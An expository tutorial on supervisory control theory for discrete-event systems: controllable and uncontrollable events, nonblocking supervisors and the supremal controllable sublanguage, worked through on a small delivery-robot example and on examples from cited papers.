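# Supremal controllable sublanguages: finding the most permissive enforceable part of a safety specification

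## Stating the problem: the system, the specification and the events that cannot be blocked

Supervisory control theory is the branch of control engineering that deals with systems whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events, such as a machine starting, a part arriving or a door closing. Engineers specify which sequences of events are acceptable, then look for a supervisor, a device or program that keeps the system to those sequences by blocking events at the right moments. No supervisor can block certain events, so the specification may be impossible to enforce as written. The supremal controllable sublanguage is the largest part of the specification that a supervisor can enforce.

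Even a sensible rule can be impossible to enforce. *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Cai, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an office printer must never break down. Nobody can enforce this rule, because no control action can prevent a working printer from breaking down.

Other cases are harder to spot. Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints*, describe a factory where one robot carries work pieces to a buffer that holds one piece, and a second robot takes them from the buffer to a processing station. The first robot may put a piece down only when the buffer is empty, and each robot must deliver a piece within five steps of picking it up. No rule forbids the first robot from picking up a piece while the buffer is full, expecting the second to empty it in the next step. But if the second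 robot then breaks down, the buffer stays full, and whether the first robot can meet its five-step limit depends on a repair that neither robot controls. The only way to prevent this is for the first robot to wait for an empty buffer before picking up a piece, which is a stricter rule than the one the engineers wrote.

The control engineers Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham worked out the theory in the 1980s, first in a two-page conference paper, *Supervision of Discrete Event Processes* (1982), and then in a full journal article, *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). Wonham, Cai and Rudie recall in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that designers had previously relied on simulation and trial and error, and often did not clearly separate the controller from the system it controlled. Ramadge and Wonham separated the two and asked which languages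 (sets of event sequences) a supervisor can make a system produce, given the set of events it can block. Their colleagues were mostly indifferent or hostile. One anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and only the third journal they tried published their article.

### The system as a set of strings

A delivery robot example illustrates all the definitions and is small enough to check by hand. The robot can reach its customer by a shortcut or a longer route. The shortcut passes through a door that may close. If the door closes, the robot can still take the stairs, where it may fall.

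| From state | Event | To state | Can a supervisor block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | a: enter the shortcut | 1 | yes |
| 0 (start) | b: take the long way | 4 | yes |
| 1 | c: deliver | 5 (delivered) | yes |
| 1 | u: the door closes | 2 | no |
| 2 | d: take the stairs | 3 | yes |
| 3 | c: deliver | 5 (delivered) | yes |
| 3 | v: fall | X (fallen) | no |
| 4 | c: deliver | 5 (delivered) | yes |

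An event is one named step, and Σ is the finite set of all events, here {a, b, c, d, u, v}. The robot's own moves and outside happenings such as the closing door are events alike. A string is a finite sequence of events: aud means that the robot enters the shortcut, the door closes and the robot takes the stairs. The empty string, written ε, stands for the moment before anything has happened. A language is any set of strings. (The word comes from computer science and has nothing to do with speech.)

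A prefix of a string is any beginning of it, including ε and the whole string. The prefix closure of a language K, written K̄, is K together with every prefix of every string in it:

K̄ = {s : st ∈ K for some string t}

So the prefix closure of {ac} is {ε, a, ac}. Prefix closure matters because a supervisor has to act partway through a task, when the string so far is only the beginning of an acceptable or unacceptable string.

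The table is already most of an automaton. Formally, an automaton G has five parts: a set of states Q, the event set Σ, a transition function δ, a starting state q₀ and a set Qm of marked states, which stand for finished tasks. The transition function gives the next state δ(q, σ) whenever event σ is possible in state q, and has no value otherwise. Control engineers call the system before any supervision the plant. L(G) is the set of all strings the plant can produce from its starting state, and Lm(G) is the set of those that end in a marked state. The robot has one marked state, 5, which gives

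L(G) = {ε, a, b, ac, au, bc, aud, audc, audv}

Lm(G) = {ac, audc, bc}

The specification is "finish without falling", or K = {ac, audc, bc}. K equals Lm(G), but it still restricts the system because its prefix closure K̄ leaves out one string of L(G). K̄ has eight strings, and L(G) has those eight plus audv, the fall. A supervisor that enforces K has to prevent audv while leaving the other eight strings possible.

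### What a supervisor may do

In their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham split Σ into controllable events Σc, which a supervisor can block at any time, and uncontrollable events Σu, which it cannot influence. Their examples of uncontrollable events are a machine breakdown, packet loss in a communication channel and outside disturbances. For the robot, Σc = {a, b, c, d} and Σu = {u, v}.

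A supervisor is then a function V. To each string s in L(G) it assigns a set V(s) ⊆ Σc of events to block next. That is the form in Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai (2026), in *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, who also use a small navigating robot with an uncontrollable move into a danger state. Ramadge and Wonham list the permitted events instead, and require that the list always include the whole of Σu, which comes to the same thing. V/G denotes the plant under supervision, and its language L(V/G) builds up one event at a time:

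- ε is in L(V/G).
- If s is in L(V/G), the plant allows σ after s, and σ is not in V(s), then sσ is in L(V/G).
- Nothing else is.

V depends on the whole string so far, which can contain more information than the current state. One of Cai's printer rules is to fix the printer after its first breakdown and sell it after the second. The printer is in the state "broken" both times, so a supervisor based on the state alone could not apply the rule. For the delivery robot, the state is enough, because exactly one string leads to each state except 5 and no events occur after 5.

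A supervisor also cannot force an event to occur. Wonham and colleagues say they chose the word "supervisor" for this reason, since a "controller" conventionally forces actions. If V leaves both a and b open at the start, something other than V determines which of them occurs. In state 1, both c (the delivery) and u (the door closing) are possible, and no supervisor can ensure that c occurs first. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) lets the supervisor force some events, and a forced event pre-empts the other possible events. If c were one of the events it could force, the supervisor could make the robot deliver before the door closed.

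A learning agent often makes the choice. Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy gives the probability with which the agent picks each action in each state. The return is the total reward along a run, often discounted so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return. Raman and colleagues point out that an MDP does not normally have uncontrollable actions, because the modeller can include an event such as a door closing in the transition probabilities. This is adequate when only the expected return matters, but if the specification is about sequences in which the door's closing is a step, that event has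 to appear in the model under its own name. The supervisor then removes actions, and the policy chooses among those that remain.

### Nonblocking

Staying safe is easy if nothing else matters. A supervisor that blocks a and b at the start prevents every fall and every delivery.

A more sensible supervisor allows the start and blocks d after the string au. The robot then never falls, because it never reaches the stairs, where the supervisor could not prevent a fall. Eclipse's *Event controllability*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for designing supervisors, gives a factory example. No supervisor can prevent a limit sensor from switching on when a moving part reaches its outer position, but it can stop the motor before the part gets there. A supervisor can therefore sometimes avoid an uncontrollable event by acting earlier. With d blocked, however, the robot stays in state 2 forever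 if the door closes.

The nonblocking requirement excludes that outcome. A supervised system is nonblocking if it can still reach a marked state from every state it can reach. Let Lm(V/G) be the strings of L(V/G) that end in a marked state. The system is nonblocking exactly when L(V/G) equals the prefix closure of Lm(V/G), which means that everything the system can do is the beginning of some finished task. With d blocked, au is still in L(V/G) but no longer begins any string in Lm(V/G), so the requirement fails.

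This requires only that finishing stay possible, so the system may still never finish. State 3 passes the test even though the robot could fall at the next step, if c comes first. Eclipse's *Reachability requirement annotations* therefore describes marking as a very weak form of liveness, meaning a guarantee of progress. The requirement also allows a system to stop for good in a marked state, as Eclipse's *Marker predicates* notes. This is harmless for the robot, whose work is done in state 5, but it might not be for a machine that should run all day.

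### What the modeller has to decide

Everything so far takes the labels in the table as given. Somebody has to choose them, and the results depend heavily on the choice.

Eclipse's *Module 3.2*, from a course on the same toolkit, gives a rule of thumb for dividing events between Σc and Σu: what actuators do is controllable, and what sensors report is uncontrollable. A supervisor can decide whether a motor starts, but not whether an operator pushes a button. But the label depends as much on the equipment as on the kind of event. In Cai's warehouse example, a supervisor can block a robot's moves only where there is a traffic light, so the model needs two events for the same motion, a controllable "move right" for places with a light and an uncontrollable one for places without. Similarly, a lock that held the delivery robot's door open would move u from Σu to Σc.

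If the modeller labels u controllable when nobody can hold the door, the calculation may return a supervisor that relies on holding it, and its guarantee does not hold. Labelling a controllable event uncontrollable will at worst make the supervisor stricter than necessary. "Uncontrollable" is therefore the safer label when in doubt, although labelling too many events this way can leave nothing to enforce.

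The split also contains no probabilities. A fall is labelled v whether it happens on one trip in a million or on every second trip. Timing is also missing, because these are what Ramadge and Wonham call logical models, which keep the order of events but discard when they happen. L(G) is the same whether the door usually stays open for a minute or for a second.

Which states to mark depends on what the modeller wants a mark to mean. Ramadge and Wonham model a machine that can be idle, working or down, and mark only "idle", so that the marked strings are completed work cycles. Cai's printer has nearly the same three states, but Cai also marks "working", because there a mark means that the printer is in good order. Both choices are reasonable. Cai then adds a fourth state, which the printer can enter once it has broken and can never leave. The printer is blocking if that state is "junk" and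 unmarked, but nonblocking if it is "sold" and marked. The two diagrams have the same arrows and differ only in whether the modeller regards the end as acceptable. For systems that repeat their work, Eclipse's *Marking* advises that marking the initial state is typically enough.

For the delivery robot, only delivery counts as finishing a trip, so state 2, where the robot waits behind a closed door, is unmarked. A designer could reasonably count waiting there as finishing too. Marking state 2 and adding au to K would then make the supervisor that blocks the stairs nonblocking.

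The robot cannot reach a marked state from X, so the unsupervised plant is blocking. Cai assumes a nonblocking plant and advises trimming one that is not, which means deleting every state that the system cannot reach or from which it can reach no marked state. For this robot, trimming would be a serious mistake. It would delete X and the event v, and K would then look enforceable because the model no longer included the fall, even though the real robot could still fall down the stairs. The plant model has to keep any state that an uncontrollable event can lead to, even if no marked state can be reached from it.

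### Two meanings of "controllable"

The word "controllable" means different things for events and for languages. An event is controllable if a supervisor can block it. A language is controllable if no uncontrollable event possible in the plant can take the system out of the language's prefix closure.

A controllable language can contain uncontrollable events, and a language made up only of controllable events may not be controllable. L(G) has strings containing the uncontrollable events u and v, but it is controllable because it already includes every string the plant can generate. The language {ac} contains only controllable events, but it is not controllable because the door may close (u) after a, and au is not a prefix of ac. Ramadge and Wonham asked what a supervisor can produce, and the answer depends on whether the language is controllable. They therefore reduced the search for a supervisor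 to finding the largest controllable language inside the acceptable one. For a specification K, this is the supremal controllable sublanguage, written sup C(K) or K↑.

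## Checking whether the specification can be enforced as written

A supervisor can enforce a specification as written only if the specification is a controllable language. Ramadge and Wonham put the definition in symbols. K is controllable if

K̄Σu ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄

K̄Σu is the set of strings formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a prefix of K. Intersecting it with L(G) keeps only the strings that the plant can produce, and all of these must be prefixes of K. That is, if s is in K̄, σ is in Σu and sσ is in L(G), then sσ must be in K̄.

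The delivery robot's specification, K = {ac, audc, bc}, cannot be enforced as written. The string aud is a prefix of a string in K, and the plant allows the uncontrollable event v after it, but audv is not a prefix of any string in K. The door closing (u) after a does not cause a violation, because au is a prefix of audc.

Whether an uncontrollable event violates the specification can depend on the string that precedes it. In the navigation example of Liu and colleagues, a disturbance d can push the robot off course in two places. After the string a, it puts the robot on another route to the goal, which the specification allows. After ac, it pushes the robot into the danger zone, so the string acd breaks the condition.

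### Why the condition is enough

Let K be a nonempty language whose prefixes are all in L(G). Then a supervisor V with L(V/G) = K̄ exists if and only if K is controllable.

To prove one direction, suppose that some V produces exactly K̄, meaning L(V/G) = K̄. Take a string s in K̄ and an uncontrollable event σ that the plant allows after s. Then s is in L(V/G), and V cannot block σ, so sσ is also in L(V/G) and therefore in K̄. Hence K is controllable.

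For the other direction, suppose that K is controllable. Cai constructs the supervisor directly. After a string s in K̄, it blocks the controllable events that would leave K̄, and no others:

V(s) = {σ ∈ Σc : sσ ∈ L(G) and sσ ∉ K̄}

After any other string it blocks nothing. Induction on string length shows that L(V/G) and K̄ are equal. Both contain ε, since K is nonempty. Assume they agree on all strings of length n. Let s be a string of that length in both languages, and let σ be an event that the plant allows after s.

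- If σ is controllable, V blocks it exactly when sσ is outside K̄, so sσ is in both languages or in neither.
- If σ is uncontrollable, V cannot block it, so sσ is in L(V/G). Controllability puts sσ in K̄ too.

The two languages therefore agree on strings of length n + 1. No other strings of that length need checking, because both languages are prefix-closed and contain only strings that the plant can produce.

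The proof also gives a practical way to build the supervisor. If K passes the check, an automaton for K̄ can run alongside the plant, and the supervisor blocks any controllable event that has no transition from the automaton's current state.

Both assumptions about K are necessary, although Raman and colleagues omit them when stating the theorem. The empty language satisfies the condition trivially, but no supervisor can produce it, because ε is always in L(V/G). And no supervisor can add strings that the plant cannot produce. The theorem also assumes that the supervisor sees every event. If some events are hidden, K must be observable as well as controllable, as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) states. Roughly, K is observable if two strings that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions.

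### What marking adds

A system that stays within a controllable language may still be unable to finish. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives an example in which operators repair a machine until its nth breakdown and then dismantle it. A supervisor can enforce this by disabling "dismantle" before the nth breakdown and "repair" after it. But the machine cannot reach a marked state once dismantled, so the supervised system is blocking. Similarly, when a supervisor keeps the delivery robot off the stairs, the resulting language, {ε, a, ac, au, b, bc}, is controllable, but the system is blocking.

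Choosing K from the marked strings, so that K ⊆ Lm(G), prevents this. If K is controllable, the supervised system produces K̄, and every string in K̄ can be extended to a string in K, which ends in a marked state.

The supervised system may still mark too many strings as finished, because it marks every string in K̄ that the plant marks, and K may leave some of these out. FAU's *Controllable Sublanguages*, from the manual of a software library for supervisory control, gives an example with two machines and a buffer between them. The plant marks a string as finished whenever it leaves both machines idle, but the specification also requires an empty buffer. After the first machine puts one piece in the buffer and stops, both machines are idle, so the plant marks a string that the specification does not.

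Ramadge and Wonham therefore add a second condition:

K̄ ∩ Lm(G) = K

A language that satisfies it is called Lm-closed. For a nonempty K ⊆ Lm(G), they show that a nonblocking supervisor with Lm(V/G) = K exists exactly when K is controllable and Lm-closed. Liu and colleagues avoid the extra condition by letting the supervisor mark strings, so that only those in K count as finished. Controllability is then enough. The choice makes no difference for the delivery robot, because K = Lm(G), which is Lm-closed.

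### Running the test

K̄ may contain infinitely many strings, so checking them one at a time may never finish. If finite automata describe the plant and the specification, we can check pairs of states instead. The product automaton runs the two automata in parallel, and each of its states is a pair (q, x), where q is the plant's state and x is the specification's. All strings that lead to the same pair have the same possible continuations, so each pair needs only one check.

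The procedure is a breadth-first search, which visits pairs in order of their distance from the start:

1. Build an automaton H for K, and delete any state of H from which no marked state is reachable, so that H generates exactly K̄. Leave the plant as it is.
2. Begin with the pair of starting states.
3. At each pair (q, x), look for an uncontrollable event that the plant allows in q and H lacks in x. If there is one, stop and return the string that led to the pair, followed by that event.
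4. Otherwise, add every new pair that the two automata can reach by an event that both allow, and go on to the next pair in line.
5. If no pairs remain, K is controllable.

The returned string is a witness that shows how the plant can leave the specification through a last step that no supervisor can stop. The search visits nearer pairs first, so no other witness is shorter.

For the delivery robot, H is the plant without the fallen state X and the event v. The search visits six pairs.

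| Shortest string to the pair | Pair | Uncontrollable events in the plant | Does H allow them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | (0, 0) | none | – |
| a | (1, 1) | u | yes |
| b | (4, 4) | none | – |
| ac | (5, 5) | none | – |
| au | (2, 2) | none | – |
| aud | (3, 3) | v | no |

At (3, 3) the search stops and returns audv.

Here both halves of each pair are the same, so the product adds nothing. The product matters when the specification depends on more than the plant's current state, as Cai's fix-then-sell rule for the printer does. The printer has four states and the rule's automaton has three, and their product has seven reachable pairs. The state "broken" appears in two of them, once for each breakdown. The specification passes the test because it allows the printer to break down in both pairs where it is working. When Cai deletes the second breakdown from the specification, the test fails,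 and Cai's software returns the pair in which the printer is working after its first repair.

A plant with m states and a specification with n states form at most mn state pairs, and the check examines at most |Σ| events for each pair. For a fixed set of events, the running time is therefore at most proportional to mn, which is the bound Ramadge and Wonham give.

Software packages differ in what they report. *Supremica*, by Malik, Åkesson and colleagues, describes a tool that returns a witness string, which engineers can replay step by step in a simulator to locate the problem. The tool in Eclipse's *Event-based controllability check* lists the places where the check fails or, if it succeeds, the controllable events that the supervisor blocks.

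Raman and colleagues instead add an error state to the specification automaton. Every event that the specification does not allow leads to this state, and the specification is uncontrollable if an uncontrollable event can lead there. The check must still include the plant. For example, in the delivery robot's specification, v would lead from the initial state to the error state, but a robot that has not yet moved cannot fall down the stairs.

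### The two-robot warehouse

The two-robot factory of Raman and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the exact wording of a rule. Each robot has six controllable actions: four moves, a pick-up and a drop. An uncontrollable fault φ takes the second robot from working to down, and an uncontrollable repair ρ takes it back. In full, the specification has three rules:

1. The first robot delivers an item to the buffer only when the buffer is empty.
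2. The second robot picks up an item from the buffer only when the buffer is full.
3. Each robot delivers an item in no more than five steps after picking it up.

A supervisor can enforce rules 1 and 2 by blocking a drop or pick-up that would come at the wrong time. Raman and colleagues conclude that the specification is not controllable because of rule 3. For the first robot, with pick-up p₁ and drop d₁, they write the rule as a limit of five actions in the string σ in any stretch p₁σd₁. But φ can leave this robot waiting at a full buffer for longer than that.

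This conclusion requires a stronger rule than their formula, which limits only deliveries that happen. A late drop violates the formula, but it is controllable, so a supervisor could satisfy the formula by blocking the late drop and leaving the robot to hold the item forever. The fault matters only if the rule also requires the delivery, for example because K contains only strings in which every pick-up is followed by a timely drop. K̄ then contains only strings after which a timely delivery is still possible. If the second robot was about to empty the buffer at the last possible moment, a fault then takes the system out of K̄.

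Raman and colleagues suggest, without a formal analysis, making the first robot wait for an empty buffer before it picks up an item. This fixes the problem they describe because only the first robot fills the buffer, so the buffer will still be empty when that robot arrives, whatever happens to the second robot.

However, rule 3 also applies to the second robot, which may break down while carrying an item from the buffer to the processing station. It cannot deliver the item until somebody repairs it, and no supervisor can prevent the fault or bring about the repair. More than five steps may pass, even if the first robot waited for an empty buffer. A supervisor could avoid this only by never letting the second robot pick anything up. The first item would then stay in the buffer, and the first robot could never pick up another.

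So the suggested repair is not enough if the second robot can break down while carrying an item. The paper leaves this unclear. It places no restriction on when φ may occur, but it gives no automaton for this factory, and its learning experiment uses a different grid with a single robot.

It is also unclear what counts as a step. If σ includes every action in the system, three faults and three repairs would use up the first robot's five steps even with an empty buffer. If the count stopped during a breakdown, a fault would no longer make the second robot miss its limit. But the same exemption for the first robot might make the original specification enforceable without changes.

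### How the test can mislead

The test compares two models, so its result can be wrong for the real system if either model is wrong. For example, if v is missing from the delivery robot's plant, as it would be after trimming, the search finds no uncontrollable event at (3, 3) and K passes the test.

A model can also include an event but leave out one of its possible outcomes. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, describe a machine that feeds a buffer with room for one part. Their supervisor lets a new part in after the buffer has unloaded the old one, and in the model, unloading always works. If a real unloading attempt fails, the old part stays in the buffer, the supervisor lets in another, and the buffer overflows.

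Labelling v controllable would also make K pass, but this mistake is easier to catch. Eclipse's list of blocked events would include v, and an engineer reading it would probably notice that a supervisor cannot block a fall. But if v is missing from the plant, it does not appear in the list.

The opposite mistake, labelling a controllable event uncontrollable, can produce a false failure. Suppose the robot must always take the long way, so that K = {bc}, and the modeller has labelled a, entering the shortcut, uncontrollable. The test returns a as its witness, although a real supervisor could block it, and so directs the engineer to the mislabelled event. A false pass gives the engineer much less information for finding the error. *What Information Really Matters in Supervisor Reduction?* (2016) describes a similar difficulty with computed supervisors. Existing tools help the designer find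 the problem in the model when the result is empty, but when it is not, the designer has to understand every transition in the supervisor to know whether the models were right.

A specification may also contain strings that the plant cannot produce. Suppose that the delivery robot's designer decides that a fall is acceptable as long as the robot gets up and delivers, and adds audvc to the specification:

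E = {ac, audc, bc, audvc}

Now audv is a prefix of a string in E, so E satisfies the controllability condition. But the robot cannot get up. A supervisor that relied on this result would let it take the stairs, and a fall would leave it in state X permanently. FAU's test function in effect intersects the specification with the plant's language L(G), which does not help because audv is in L(G). Liu and colleagues instead intersect the specification with the marked language before testing, setting K = Lm(G) ∩ E. This removes audvc, which the plant cannot complete, and leaves {ac, audc, bc}. The test then fails, with audv as the witness.

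## What the largest enforceable part is, and why there is exactly one

A specification that fails the test may still have parts that pass. The delivery robot's K = {ac, audc, bc} has only eight subsets, so we can test them all. The four that contain audc fail, because the robot may fall after aud. {ac} and {ac, bc} also fail, because the door may close after a and neither language has a string that begins with au. Only {bc} and the empty language pass. The largest enforceable part of K is therefore {bc}. To enforce it, the supervisor blocks the shortcut at the start, so the robot always takes the long way.

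Ramadge and Wonham showed that every specification has a largest enforceable part when the supervisor sees every event. If there were no largest part, the designer might have to choose between two enforceable parts that each contain strings the other lacks, because no enforceable part contains both. Most specifications have infinitely many subsets, so nobody can find the largest enforceable part by testing them one by one.

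Let C(K) be the family of all controllable languages that lie inside K. The supremal controllable sublanguage is the union of this family:

sup C(K) = ⋃ {M : M ⊆ K and M is controllable}

The union contains every controllable sublanguage of K, and it lies inside K because each of them does. We still have to prove that the union is controllable.

### Why the union is controllable

Let M be the union of languages M₁, M₂ and so on. The proof uses the fact that the prefix closure of M, written M̄, is the union of the prefix closures M̄ᵢ. This is true because a string is a prefix of something in M exactly when it is a prefix of something in one of the Mᵢ.

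Now suppose that every Mᵢ is controllable. Take a string s in M̄ and an uncontrollable event σ that the plant allows after s.

1. Since s is in M̄, it is in M̄ᵢ for some i.
2. Since Mᵢ is controllable, sσ is in M̄ᵢ.
3. Since M̄ᵢ is part of M̄, sσ is in M̄.

So M is controllable. The argument works for any number of languages, including infinitely many.

Cai illustrates this with a rule that a printer may break down only once. Nobody can enforce the rule as written, because a repaired printer may break down again. Cai gives two controllable sublanguages, neither of which contains the other. In one, the owner has to sell the printer after its first breakdown. In the other, the owner can only repair it, and must then never start it again. Their union is the largest enforceable part of the rule. It lets the owner sell or repair the printer, and forbids only starting it after a repair.

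Cai lists the empty language, these two languages and their union as the whole family C(K), but the family is infinite. For example, a supervisor could also forbid cancelling print jobs from the tenth job on, or from the eleventh. Cai's result is still correct because the union contains all of these languages.

The intersection of two controllable languages is not always controllable. Suppose the delivery robot had two safe ways to finish after the door closes, x and y. Then {ac, aux} and {ac, auy} would both be controllable, but their intersection, {ac}, would not, because u may follow a. Both languages contain a string that begins with au, but they have no such string in common. Ramadge and Wonham note that intersections of prefix-closed controllable languages are always controllable.

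Because the largest enforceable part is unique, two correct programs must return the same language for the same models, though they may represent it by different automata. Ramadge and Wonham warn that some extensions of the theory, to communication delays and simultaneous events, lose this uniqueness. Control with hidden events also loses it, because a union of observable languages need not be observable, as Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) point out in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*.

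### Stricter than the specification

sup C(K) is a subset of K, so it forbids everything that K forbids and usually more. "Most permissive" may sound like a relaxed safety rule, but the rule stays in force. The robot's fall, audv, remains forbidden, and the supervisor now also rules out ac and audc, which K allowed. The designer gives up only the demand that every behaviour in K stay available.

The smallest controllable language that contains K approximates K from above. *The infimal closed controllable superlanguage and its application in supervisory control* studies this language for cases where the strict solution excludes too much of K.

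### What an empty result means

The empty language is controllable, so C(K) has at least one member and sup C(K) always exists. But sup C(K) may be the empty language. If it is, and K ⊆ Lm(G), then no nonblocking supervisor can restrict the plant's finished tasks to those in K.

Suppose the long way is closed, so the robot can only use the shortcut and K = {ac, audc}. No nonempty subset of K is controllable, so the result is empty. This means that no supervisor can prevent every fall and also keep a delivery possible. A supervisor can still keep the robot safe by blocking a at the start, but then the robot never delivers anything.

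To find out which requirement makes the result empty, the designer can repeat the calculation with K̄ in place of K, which drops the requirement to finish but keeps the safety rule. With the long way closed, sup C(K̄) is {ε, a, ac, au}, so safety alone is achievable. If this result were also empty, uncontrollable events alone could take the plant out of K̄ from the start, because otherwise the strings of uncontrollable events that the plant can produce would form a nonempty controllable part of K̄. The designer would then have to change the equipment or the specification.

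A nonempty result may still be useless. If the starting state is marked, as it often is for systems that repeat their work, K may contain the empty string ε. The result can then be {ε}, which the supervisor enforces by preventing any event from occurring.

A designer can guard against this by stating a minimum as well as a maximum. Ziller and Cury (1994), in *On the Supremal L-Controllable Sublanguage of a Non Prefix-Closed Language*, recall the problem that Ramadge and Wonham solved. Given a language A of tasks that must remain possible, the problem is to find a nonblocking supervisor whose finished tasks include all of A and nothing outside K. If K is Lm-closed, such a supervisor exists exactly when sup C(K) is nonempty and contains A. Suppose the delivery robot must be able to deliver through the open door, so that A = {ac}. Since sup C(K) = {bc} does not contain ac, no supervisor can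 allow this delivery and still enforce K. The same sup C(K) can be used to check any other choice of A.

This depends on sup C(K) being Lm-closed whenever K is. *On the Computation of Supremal Sublanguages Relevant to Supervisory Control* (Moor, Baier and colleagues, 2012) proves a more general form of this result. Let M = sup C(K), and take any string of K that is a prefix of a string in M. Adding it to M would leave the prefix closure M̄ unchanged, so the enlarged language would still be controllable. Since M is already the largest controllable sublanguage of K, it must contain every such string. If K is Lm-closed, any string of M̄ that the plant marks is in K, and hence in M.

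### What "most permissive" means

Ramadge and Wonham call sup C(K) "optimal" and "minimally restrictive". Both terms refer only to set inclusion, so a language counts as more permissive than any other language it contains. Wonham and colleagues call this kind of optimality qualitative and trace it to earlier work on linear control systems, in which engineers looked for the largest subspace with a required property.

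The same idea applies to supervisors. Let V be the supervisor that enforces sup C(K), and let V′ be any other nonblocking supervisor that completes only tasks in K. Every string possible under V′ is also possible under V, so if V′ allows an event after some string, V also allows it after that string.

Ramadge and Wonham also write that sup C(K) requires "the least amount of control action". This is true after each string that both the most permissive supervisor and a stricter one allow, but the most permissive supervisor can refuse more events in total. Suppose the shortcut had ten doors, each with its own dangerous staircase, and the designer cared only about falls. The most permissive supervisor would block the stairs in ten places, while a stricter one could block only the entrance to the shortcut.

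Probabilities and rewards do not affect the result either. The largest enforceable part of the robot's K is {bc} no matter how rarely the door closes, and even if a delivery by the shortcut has ten times the reward of one by the long way.

Inclusion guarantees that the agent's highest possible expected return is at least as great under V as under V′ if the agent chooses every controllable event itself and may also wait. The agent can then follow under V any policy it could have followed under V′. It may still collect less under V if it chooses badly among the extra options.

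### The largest fixpoint

The definition as a union proves that sup C(K) exists but gives no practical way to find it. Wonham and Ramadge (1984), in *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language*, gave a second description that does, and developed it in a journal article of the same title (1987). They used an operator Ω, which turns one language into another. A fixpoint of Ω is a language J that the operator leaves unchanged, so that Ω(J) = J. The operator is

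Ω(J) = K ∩ sup{T : T = T̄ and TΣu ∩ L(G) ⊆ J̄}

T must be prefix-closed, and no uncontrollable event that the plant allows may lead from a string in T to a string outside J̄. The union of all languages that meet these conditions also meets them, so there is a largest one, which "sup" denotes. Ω(J) keeps a string of K if, after every prefix of the string, each uncontrollable event that the plant allows leads to a prefix of a string in J.

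Two properties of Ω connect it to the union:

- Ω is monotone: if J₁ ⊆ J₂, then Ω(J₁) ⊆ Ω(J₂). A larger J makes the condition easier to satisfy.
- J is a controllable sublanguage of K exactly when J ⊆ Ω(J). This inclusion means that every string of J is in K, and that no uncontrollable event leads out of J̄.

*Coalgebra, Concurrency, and Control* (Rutten, 1999) uses a general theorem that the greatest fixpoint of a monotone operator is the union of all J with J ⊆ Ω(J). The proof is short in this case. Let M = sup C(K). M is controllable, so M ⊆ Ω(M). Applying Ω to both sides gives Ω(M) ⊆ Ω(Ω(M)), so Ω(M) is also a controllable sublanguage of K. M contains every such sublanguage, so Ω(M) ⊆ M, and hence M = Ω(M). Any other fixpoint is a controllable sublanguage of K, so it lies inside M.

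A controllable sublanguage need not be a fixpoint of Ω. The empty language is controllable, but for the delivery robot Ω(∅) = {bc}, because no uncontrollable event can occur at any point along bc.

To find the largest fixpoint, start with K₀ = K and apply the operator repeatedly, so that Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ). For the delivery robot:

| Language | String that Ω removes next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| K₀ = {ac, audc, bc} | audc | v may follow aud, and audv is not a prefix of anything in K₀ |
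| K₁ = {ac, bc} | ac | u may follow a, and au is not a prefix of anything in K₁ |
| K₂ = {bc} | none | no uncontrollable event can occur along bc |

The first step keeps the string ac because the robot could still finish by the stairs if the door closed. Removing audc rules out that route, so ac must be removed too.

No step removes a string in M, because if M ⊆ Kⱼ, then M = Ω(M) ⊆ Ω(Kⱼ) = Kⱼ₊₁. If the sequence stops changing, it has therefore reached M. Wonham and Ramadge proved that the sequence stops after finitely many steps when the languages are regular, meaning that finite automata can describe them. For other languages, it may never stop changing. Moor and colleagues show that the intersection of all the Kⱼ always contains M but may also contain other strings.

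### A formula for prefix-closed specifications

If K is prefix-closed, every prefix of an acceptable string is acceptable in itself, so the robot may stop anywhere. No repetition is then necessary. For a prefix-closed K inside L(G), Brandt, Garg and colleagues (1990), in *Formulas for calculating supremal controllable and normal sublanguages*, gave a formula that finds the answer in one step:

sup C(K) = K \ [(L(G) \ K)/Σu*]Σ*

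The backslash means "minus". The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. L(G) \ K is the set of violations: strings that the plant can produce but K forbids.
2. Σu* is the set of all finite strings of uncontrollable events, including ε. The slash is a quotient, which removes endings: A/Σu* contains every string s for which some w in Σu* makes sw a string in A. The quotient here contains the violations, plus every string from which uncontrollable events alone can lead to one.
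3. Σ* is the set of all finite strings of events. Appending it adds every continuation of the strings in the quotient, because a supervisor that prevents a string also prevents everything after it.
4. Subtracting the result from K leaves the largest enforceable part.

For the delivery robot, take the prefix closure K̄ = {ε, a, b, ac, au, bc, aud, audc} as the specification. The only violation is audv. Removing the uncontrollable ending v gives aud, but the next event back, d, is controllable, so the quotient is {aud, audv}. Appending Σ* gives every string that begins with aud. Of these, K̄ contains aud and audc, and subtracting them leaves

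sup C(K̄) = {ε, a, b, ac, au, bc}

A supervisor enforces this language by blocking the stairs.

The language that remains after applying the formula is controllable. Suppose an uncontrollable event led from a remaining string to a violation or to a removed string. Then either uncontrollable events alone could lead from the remaining string to a violation, or one of its prefixes was already in the quotient. In both cases the formula would have removed that string, so no such event exists. The formula also removes nothing unnecessarily, because every removed string has a prefix from which uncontrollable events can lead to a violation, and no controllable sublanguage of K can contain such a string.

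sup C(K̄) is larger than sup C(K), which was {bc}, with prefix closure {ε, b, bc}. The robot may enter the shortcut and wait behind a closed door if only safety matters, but it must not enter if it must always be able to finish. Moor and colleagues show that the prefix closure of sup C(K) always lies inside sup C(K̄).

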